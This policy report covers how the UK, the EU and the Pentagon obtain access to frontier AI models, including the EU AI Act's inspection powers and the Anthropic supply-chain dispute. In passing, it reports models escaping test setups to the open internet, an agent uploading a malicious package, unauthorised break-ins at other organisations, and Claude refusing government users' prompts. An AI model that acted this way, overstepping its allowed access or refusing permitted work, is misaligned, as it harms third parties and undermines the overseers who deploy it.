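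The administration reversed itself within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Narayan confirmed this on the record to Bloomberg the next day, as quoted in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the Telegraph also named Google DeepMind among the companies concerned. If so, Washington can influence even a developer headquartered in London when its parent company is American.

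The reports of the reversal mention no written terms, and neither government appears to have published any. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The new arrangement has worked at least once, when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its launch. But officials ended the September hold as informally as they had started it, and they could presumably reimpose it the same way.

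### Two permissions instead of one

The US government is not a party to any of Britain's memoranda with the developers, yet it could stop the cooperation they describe. A foreign government can satisfy a developer, as AISI had satisfied Anthropic for more than a year, and still lose access because the company's home government objects. Similarly, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the export directive ended the offer within days.

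Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 news by calling for mandatory testing, because an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". A British law requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not available there. For a model on sale in Britain, such a law would give the developer a good reason to refuse an informal American request. But if Washington issued an order like the one in June, the developer would have to break American law or leave the British market, and would almost certainly leave.

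The argument for letting the US test first is strongest for models that are good at finding software flaws, because some of those flaws will be in American government systems. In June an official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the US national security apparatus was hardened, possibly within a few weeks, as Transformer reported. If a foreign agency gets such a model first, it may learn about weaknesses in American networks before their owners can fix them. Each additional tester also means more passwords that someone might steal and, often, a version of the model with reduced safeguards that must be contained. AISI's July incident, in which agents under test took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, gave American officials a fair reason to ask about its security.

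That is a good argument for giving American testers a short head start, but it does not justify a hold with no end date or a directive that put the same restriction on Britain as on Russia. Keeping a model from AISI also does little about the developers' own security, which may be a bigger weakness. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that it would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

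There may also be a political motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. Foreign institutes that rely on early access to American models could then appear to be trying to govern American technology from abroad. McBride considers any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal suggests he was too pessimistic in the short run.

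The allies reply that the United States also loses by shutting them out. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that British defenders can't find may hurt American companies too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign safety institutes does not make the United States readier for a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the evidence and cooperation it would need. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If Washington keeps a model from AISI, American officials lose the chance to learn from the better-funded team.

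Much of this disagreement is about timing. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch. AISI has 20 days for its own tests if American officials finish in 10, but only two if they take 28. Unless the developer then delays the launch, letting the Americans go first effectively denies AISI access. Letting both institutes test at once would avoid this, but the Americans would lose their head start. A fixed limit of a week or two on the American review would be a reasonable compromise that allies could plan around.

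### Learning at second hand

A foreign government that can't get access to a model may still receive information from Washington. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

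Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to those standards faster. The US government told the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, about the discovery. The NCSC confirmed that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

Expertise is valuable in such a case because a mathematician can check an argument without access to the model that found it. If the American briefing included the argument, the NCSC's specialists could follow each step, try the attack on a weakened version of an algorithm, and estimate how much computing power the full attack would need. They could then advise which British systems to replace first. A government without such specialists would have to take the same briefing's conclusions on trust. How much the Americans shared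 is not public, but the NCSC needed people who knew the existing research well to judge that the result was new.

Claims about what a model can do are much harder to check this way. If American officials told AISI that an unreleased model had broken into a hardened network in 12 attempts out of 12, its staff would know to ask whether anyone was defending the network and whether the safeguards were off. The answers could show them that the test was weak, but they couldn't repeat the test without the model. Similarly, the NCSC could confirm the weaknesses described in the cryptography briefing, but it would need the models to find out how easily they could discover more.

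Other countries depend on Britain in the same way. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), after AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many governments wanted to learn from its work and named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners. Their testers can apply AISI's methods to any model they can obtain, but they rely on AISI's results for models that only selected testers receive. An American decision to keep such a model from Britain therefore leaves these countries less informed too.

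## The European Union's negotiations for Mythos and its legal powers

The European Union has a legal right to examine AI models, which Britain lacks, but its testing capacity is not as strong as Britain's. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to advanced AI models and fine developers that refuse. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 that September under a voluntary arrangement that had taken five months to reach.

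### Five months of talks

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, by the EU's cybersecurity team CERT-EU, counts twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. None was an EU institution. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted access because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use. Anthropic repeatedly replied that a model so good at finding flaws was too easy to misuse.

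The Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings that spring but made little progress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, calling for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, warned that once the legal powers began in August, the Commission would secure access to Mythos if necessary.

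Commission officials then flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. The company told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Anthropic had already signalled that it would soon release models of this class more widely, so it was giving up less than it would have in April. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that the EU had to set up a secure way of using the model before ENISA could have access.

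The US export directive of 12 June stopped Anthropic from carrying out the offer with its newest models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early users of the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, while ENISA lost its chance to get it. The talks continued, and ENISA and Anthropic met on 18 June, according to LeoDex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, though this is a cryptocurrency company's news page and not a strong source.

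The directive explains only part of the delay. The export controls were in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and the first confirmed testing. After the controls ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to organisations that American officials had approved, which may explain some of the remaining delay. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the two sides also spent months arguing about the nature and scope of ENISA's access.

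On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. On 9 September the company had disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download.

### What is known about the terms

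Neither side has published the agreement. The Commission has confirmed which model ENISA received, but almost everything else reported about it comes from unnamed sources or journalists' guesses.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did ENISA get? | Mythos 5, without version 5.1 | Confirmed by the Commission |
| What may ENISA use it for? | Defensive work only | Reported by Techzine |
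| How far can Anthropic reach into EU systems? | Under negotiation in June, outcome unknown | Reported by the Financial Times from unnamed sources |
| May ENISA share its findings? | Glasswing partners may tell regulators, security teams and the press, but ENISA's own terms are unknown | General rule of the programme |
| Which systems may ENISA test, and what may it tell member states? | Unknown | The Next Web's guess at what the two sides disagreed about |
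| Which safeguards does its version have? | Unknown | Neither side has said |
| Does ENISA pay? | Unknown | Still open in June |

heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, describes the third question as how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. This is unusual, because the worry in most access agreements is that a government will learn the developer's secrets, not the reverse. To find flaws in a system, Mythos has to read the code or probe the system while it runs. Other Glasswing partners use the model through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If ENISA does the same, a list of unrepaired flaws in European government software could end up on an American company's computers, within reach of American law. That would be a good reason to spend the summer negotiating terms, although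 nobody has confirmed that this issue caused the delay.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that different configurations can produce different results, so the missing detail about safeguards matters for what ENISA can learn. ENISA has published no findings that would help settle the question.

### OpenAI's quicker offers

OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's difficulties by offering the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software flaws, in May. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission with the offer and said the company was also contacting member states. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that ENISA later received the successor,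 GPT-5.6-Cyber, and then GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week.

Comparing that week with Anthropic's five months overstates OpenAI's generosity. OpenAI was releasing Astra anyway, whereas Anthropic has never put Mythos on general sale. OpenAI also faced no export directive in September. AISI tested Astra before its release, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave Britain access before the EU.

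OpenAI still benefited from its approach, because it looked cooperative while Anthropic looked obstructive, and it gained an introduction to national governments that might become customers. The public record shows little that it gave up in return. Anthropic kept control over who could use its most dangerous model and had time to negotiate restrictions, but it lost goodwill. When it did appear before Parliament's internal market committee, on 14 July, it sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of the head of public policy the committee had asked for. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe" (quoted in White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

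Despite OpenAI's goodwill, by October the Commission had sent both companies formal questions about their models' break-ins at other organisations.

### What the EU wanted to learn

Officials gave two reasons for wanting Mythos. The first was to understand the danger. Regnier said in June that they needed "a clear picture on the potential risks" and that more such models were coming (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Lucilla Sioli directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. She had told Parliament on 6 May that her staff had already analysed Mythos and found significant capabilities. They had no access to the model, so they were presumably working from what Anthropic and AISI had published. Sioli also said that Mythos was better at hacking because it was better at other things, and that other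 models would soon catch up. If so, a single round of tests on Mythos would soon be out of date, and officials needed a way to assess each new model as it arrived.

The other reason was defence. At the same hearing, Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, warned against making the whole discussion about one model and said she wanted member states to finish implementing existing cybersecurity law, which would protect them against many attacks regardless of who had Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already repairing their software with weaker models. These are fair reasons not to treat the lack of access as an emergency, though they don't help a bank that wants to know whether Mythos has found a vulnerability in its payment system.

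The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, combines the two aims, which its factsheet lists as understanding advanced AI and its risks before release and gaining know-how in using the models for cybersecurity. The Commission and ENISA will write a blueprint for access to advanced models. They also plan a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, where organisations in sectors such as energy and health can test AI systems. CADE's *European Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI* adds that the Commission will fund a European capacity to evaluate models, which should start work in 2027 and support the AI Office.

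The plan includes no new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) described it in Euronews as mostly recommendations, with Brussels relying on negotiation to gain access to American models. That criticism is reasonable when applied to the access blueprint, which cannot oblige a company to supply anything, but less fair when applied to the evaluation capacity, because the Commission already had the legal powers and needed people and equipment to use them.

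How Anthropic built Mythos hardly came up in public. The members of Parliament who questioned Greenberg in July asked about American control over access and the safety of European users. Knowledge of training methods would help with one of the action plan's objectives, expanding Europe's own AI for cybersecurity, but it is also what a developer would be least willing to share. ENISA's staff therefore seem likely to learn from their arrangement what Mythos can do and how to work with it, while the Commission would have to use its legal powers to find out how a developer trains its models.

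### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission a sequence of powers, starting with requests for information under *Article 91*. The Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for anything else needed to check its compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on models among this material. The Commission must state what it wants, why and by when. A developer that sends incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine.

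The second step is to examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets officials do this to check compliance when the answers under Article 91 have proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts may prompt a systemic-risk investigation. Before any evaluation, the AI Office consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

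The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, defines "other technical means" much more precisely than Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain defines "priority technical access". Access may extend to the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Officials may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. It must also switch off its logs of the Commission's activity if officials require this to protect the test. No published British or American agreement gives officials rights nearly this broad.

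The same regulation protects developers. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain adequate security. The Commission must consider whether they have ties to any developer, and a company can object to an expert on grounds such as lack of independence. If the Commission is considering a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The Commission must also keep business secrets out of what it discloses to others.

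The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall. It can act before opening formal proceedings if the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach.

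These powers have a gap that matters for Mythos. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to the annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The powers may therefore not cover a developer's strongest internal system until launch. A model that goes only to chosen partners is harder to classify, and a threat to withdraw it from sale has little force if it was never on sale. Article 92 contradicts The Next Web's general claim in June that the Act had no mechanism to compel an American company to share its most powerful model, but the claim may hold for a model that a company keeps out of Europe altogether. An American export order could also block compliance with the Act, as it could with a British law.

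### Whether the Commission has used its powers

The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect six days before that date, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, but did not change the enforcement date or Articles 91 and 92. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI products whose maker built the underlying model and to those that form part of the largest online platforms.

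On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes that they were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the letters to 1 September and says more than 30 companies received them. The 24 August date is probably more reliable, because Mätzler's firm deals with the AI Office on its clients' behalf.

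Regnier was more forceful on 11 September, the day after he confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos. Asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Virkkunen disclosed requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the AI Office sent the requests only after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.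 If the formal answers are also insufficient, the office will have met the first condition for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission may still face a legal fight. Bot Mutiny and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents like these. The Act's definition excludes models still in development, so a developer has an obvious argument that incidents during internal testing aren't covered. The Commission has not announced any compulsory evaluation of a model, or any fine on a developer, under these rules. ENISA's tests don't count as a compulsory evaluation, since the Act gives that power to the Commission rather than to ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, and Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic for the access.

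### Who would do the testing

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams when its powers began, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team, which deals with the most advanced models, had 38 staff, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. Neither source reports how many of the 38 are engineers who could test a model. Even if all 38 were, AISI would have well over twice as many technical staff, and it doesn't have to enforce a law.

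The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, is now chief scientific adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports.

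Outside experts could fill some of the gap, but there are few of them. The people best able to attack a frontier model's safeguards often work for testing organisations that have contracts with developers. When the Commission appoints experts, the July regulation requires it to consider any such contract from at least the previous 12 months, including contracts with a different developer. The rule is a sensible guard against conflicts of interest, but it will make some of the most experienced testers harder to appoint.

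### Whether a right without staff is worth having

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argued in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that the legal text was mostly adequate but the EU lacked the institutional capacity to use it. It wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate hacking abilities itself, without relying on developers' assessments. CEPS saw ENISA's weeks of petitioning as evidence that the EU was "queuing" for a technology it hoped to shape.

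With the legal right alone, the Commission would not have learned much about Mythos. Even if Anthropic had granted full employee-level access on 3 August, somebody would have had to design the tests, build a realistic network to attack, and contain an agent that might try to leave it. AISI had needed five months to prepare one such network, Zero Energy. The EU does not expect to have its own evaluation capacity until 2027. Until then, it could run borrowed or simple tests, and it would struggle to tell whether a disappointing result came from the model or the test.

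Requesting documents takes fewer people, since a lawyer can draft the request and fining a developer for ignoring it requires no technical evidence. But detecting a misleading answer takes the same technical experience as judging an auditor's report.

Defenders of the law can reply that a legal power affects negotiations even when nobody uses it. The timing partly supports this. Regnier threatened in May to use the August powers, Anthropic made its offer within weeks, and ENISA had the model less than six weeks after the powers took effect. Anthropic had also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and wants to sell in Europe, so it had reason to avoid becoming the first test case.

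But the timing also fits other explanations. Anthropic was widening access to its strongest models by June, Washington lifted its controls at the end of that month, and the EU needed time to set up secure access. The Next Web noted in September that the Commission had not said whether the pressure led to the deal. The absence of Mythos 5.1 doesn't prove that the threat was empty, since AISI didn't get that version either.

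The threat also depends on whether companies expect the Commission to carry it out. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. A developer might therefore expect the Commission to hesitate before fining it. In July, the research organisation SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early, arguing that the first three to six months would probably set expectations for years.

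The right probably helped the EU in the talks, though less than the timing suggests. It would help more with a larger technical staff, because a developer has little reason to fear an inspection that the EU can't carry out. Staff would also be useful without the right, as AISI has shown. The EU could therefore gain more in the next year from filling its proposed posts and getting its test platform running than from any new legal power. The AI Office could also learn from ENISA's work on Mythos and Astra, if the unpublished terms allow ENISA to share its findings.

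## The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gets access to AI models mainly as a customer, whereas the European Commission has a legal right to inspect them. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to use the companies' "technology and talent" (CDAO, 2025). Each company could earn up to $200 million from its contract, but that amount was not guaranteed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the contracts would narrow the knowledge gap between the department and the private sector.

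Buying AI can be a good way for a government to learn about it, because the contract can include time with the supplier's engineers. AISI relies on goodwill for that time. But a customer can also end up with a product that works without understanding why, and then has to call the supplier whenever something goes wrong.

### What the military bought

The news site The Intercept obtained the contracts by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Each company agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for work ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat. The companies also agreed to share what they know:

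| What the contracts provide | What officials could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The companies' best models, and prototypes for military tasks | How to use the models |
| Briefings on how well frontier models perform | What the models can do |
| Projections of how frontier AI will develop | Where the next models are heading |
| Forecasts of the risks of coming models | Which dangers to prepare for |
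| Seminars, and simulated crises with engineers and policy experts | How to use the models, and where they might fail |
| OpenAI engineers working with military staff, added in 2026 | How to install, use and repair the system |

No published British memorandum goes this far on future models. The Pentagon is paying for forecasts to avoid "strategic surprise", but they may not be very good. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the developers' risk forecasts so far have included little evidence and tend to emphasize dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon can compare forecasts from several companies, which might reveal exaggeration by one of them but not a bias they all share.

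The department may also give the companies military test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies need some of this information to build anything useful, but the department would have to keep a second set of test questions to itself.

An amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI to post engineers to places such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, to help government employees set up and use the system. An officer who works beside an engineer for six months can learn things that aren't in any manual. But if the engineer does all the difficult work, the government loses most of that knowledge when the engineer leaves.

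### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also wanted a custom version of OpenAI's technology that would rarely refuse a request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the phrase "minimal refusal rates" from a contract document labelled P00003.

A military buyer has a practical reason to ask for fewer refusals. Developers train commercial models to decline some requests about weapons, disease and hacking, which are ordinary subjects for a defence ministry. Even rare refusals can stop an AI agent partway through a long task. An agent that refuses 2 per cent of steps at random will complete a 50-step task without a refusal only about 36 per cent of the time. But refusals are one of the few limits that still work after a developer hands over a model, and a model trained to almost never refuse would probably also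 help with an unlawful order.

The episode is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to it. The company says that it rejected the wording, that the Pentagon removed it, and that The Intercept received an early draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Biddle also describes a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, that indicates OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003.

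### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

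In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

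Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier for security reasons. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

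The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, told him by email that the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

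### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two laws (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed the other in 2010 to stop attackers from tampering with the military's equipment, and Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls its use against Anthropic unprecedented.

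The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, so contractors still couldn't use Claude on defence contracts. The court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

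The final rulings also conflict. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and misused the 2010 law. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found in that case that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

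Part of the difference comes from the laws' wording. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. That wording is easier to apply to an American company that openly sets limits. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law did not authorise the exclusion.

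The courts also disagreed about the facts. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). A month earlier, Lin had in effect answered this argument by noting that the disputed limits had also been in force for two years without trouble. She relied on a memo in which Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal clearly mattered, but the memo is strong evidence that Anthropic's public criticism did too.

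On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. Lin's ruling rejects the much wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

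### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use has some power over military operations, and a commander may not discover this until fighting has begun. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer who must plan around that call has good reason to choose another product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

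The D.C. Circuit added that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, which remain in the model whatever the contract permits. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In 2025, for example, a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but soldiers could not wait for a similar fix in the middle of an operation.

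Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, a judgment based on the company's own training and tests. A manufacturer that knows a part will crack under a certain load should warn customers and may refuse to sell the part for that use. Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

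This argument is weaker for surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about the product. But he also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. That may well be true, but it is a political judgement, and a software company has no special authority to make it. Anthropic could still decline the work on moral grounds, as any company may.

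The Pentagon is entitled to refuse to buy a product with limits on its use, as Lin accepted, and Anthropic is entitled to refuse to sell one without them. But neither position justifies forbidding a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude to do its accounts.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI also reached agreements soon after. OpenAI told The Intercept that its contract rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

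The first two of these look very similar to the limits that the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's because of how they were worded. Hegseth had demanded a lawful-use clause in every contract, so OpenAI's limits may forbid only what the law already forbids. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might settle the question, but the government redacted all of it. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just taken the business.

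Much less is known about the rest. The released contracts with Google and xAI have no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' agreements covering classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced another round of contracts. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the number at eight and criticizes the department for giving virtually no details of the terms.

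### Control over use and control over inspection

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about control over use, meaning the power to decide what a model may do and for whom. Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models sounds more like a demand for control over inspection, which is the power to examine a model and find out how it behaves and why. A government can have a lot of one kind of control and little of the other.

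Under a contract for all lawful uses, the Pentagon has nearly complete control over how it uses a model, but its inspection of the model seems to be mostly black-box. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new version of Claude by giving it prompts that resembled real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. These tests were independent, since Anthropic did not supervise them. But The Intercept reports no clause in any of the contracts that lets military staff study a model's weights or training, although the redactions could conceal one. By contrast, developers have given AISI deep access to test their safeguards, but it cannot tell anyone how to use a model.

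Anthropic had some control over how the Pentagon used Claude but almost no way to inspect that use. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A developer in this position can enforce its limits only if somebody tells it about a breach. If the government held a model's weights itself, as some have proposed, officials could both control the model's use and inspect it.

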